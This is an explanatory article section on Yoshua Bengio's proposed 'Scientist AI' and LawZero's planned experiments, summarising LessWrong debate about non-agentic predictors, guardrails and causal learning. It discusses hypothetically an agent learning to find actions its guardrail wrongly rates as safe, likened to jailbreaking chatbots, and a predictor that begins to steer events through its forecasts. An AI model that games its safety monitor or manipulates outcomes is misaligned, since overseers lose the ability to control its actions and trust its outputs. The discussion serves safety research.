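Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* replied that an agent's outputs are worrying because they are selected to cause certain outcomes, even if people try to prevent those outcomes. An oracle's outputs depend on what is true, regardless of how people plan to respond. Suppose a user announces that she will play whichever move gets the lowest rating. A system designed to make her win would give the best move the lowest rating, but a system that only rated moves would not change its ratings. This difference applies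 to any system that can understand the announcement. An ordinary chess program can't, and would produce the same ratings however it was described, so Raymond D is right about his own example.

The commenter also described a spectrum of training methods. At one end is a system rewarded over several years for a company's share price, and at the other is one scored directly on its outputs rather than on their effects. Reinforcement learning for language models lies between them. Raymond D agreed that moving toward the second end reduces agency, but he still thought the paper drew too sharp a line and that its protections would probably fail for systems with superhuman abilities.

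A predictor with no goals can also become part of an agent with little extra code, as Bengio intends. The code uses the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal and how likely it is to cause harm, and then picks one. If one action would succeed with probability 0.9 but cause harm with probability 0.2, and another would succeed with probability 0.7 and almost never cause harm, the code picks the second. Whether the system is an agent depends on whether one counts the code as part of it, which is the sort of dependence Abel and colleagues describe.

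Bengio recognises that a separately trained agent could learn to find actions that the guardrail wrongly rates as safe, much as people find prompts that defeat a chatbot's safeguards. He therefore wants one network to serve as both agent and guardrail, with training that avoids pushing the agent towards actions about which the guardrail is uncertain. By this stage he is describing an agent whose goals come from its user and whose predictions remain honest, rather than a reasoner without goals in the world.

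### Whether a disinterested scientist is a worse one

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong post, objects that the best way to do science is to seek out information, so a system that doesn't will fall behind those that do. The post adds that working out what causes what requires either acting or adding causal assumptions to passive data. For example, if people who take a vitamin are healthier, the vitamin may help them, or healthy people may be more likely to take it.

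A commenter answered that useful assumptions are easy to find, such as that causes generally come before effects and that people are usually right when they say one thing causes another. The Predictor can also learn from other people's experiments. If its data include a trial that assigned the vitamin at random, it can draw the same conclusion as the scientists who ran the trial.

It can't choose the next trial. That is a considerable loss in some fields, as Gwern's comparison of chosen and random data points illustrates. The loss is much smaller in mathematics, because most of the useful experiments are calculations. Bengio proposes adding an agent that would suggest experiments according to how much uncertainty each would remove, with the guardrail rejecting harmful ones. This would bring action on the world back into the research, though in a separate part of the system.

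The commenters also objected that if a predictor needs more computing power than an agent to reach the same level of ability, training it with that extra power might bring back some of the agency its designers had avoided. Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be at least as capable as current models, because it learns causes that stay the same when circumstances change. Both predictions are about systems that nobody had trained at full scale when he gave the interview.

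### Building it

In April 2026, Bengio described two planned sets of experiments. In the first, LawZero would train models with fewer than 10 billion weights from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. In the second, it would fine-tune larger existing models and track whether they became less deceptive without losing ability. He reported that most of the openly available models LawZero had tried so far did worse on standard benchmarks after even a little fine-tuning on any data, probably because their developers had fitted them too closely to those benchmarks. This makes it hard to tell whether the new training reduces ability or only undoes that fitting.

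LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced the technical paper on July 2. Later that month, LawZero (2026) reported that the chip company NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In November, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the system as under development.

The planned comparisons should show whether the training makes models more honest. To test whether it also keeps their reasoning free of goals in the world, LawZero could give a trained system two versions of the bank example that differ only in whether depositors will see the forecast, and ask in each for the probability that the bank would fail if nobody saw one. An honest Predictor would give the same answer in both cases, but one that had begun to steer events might not.
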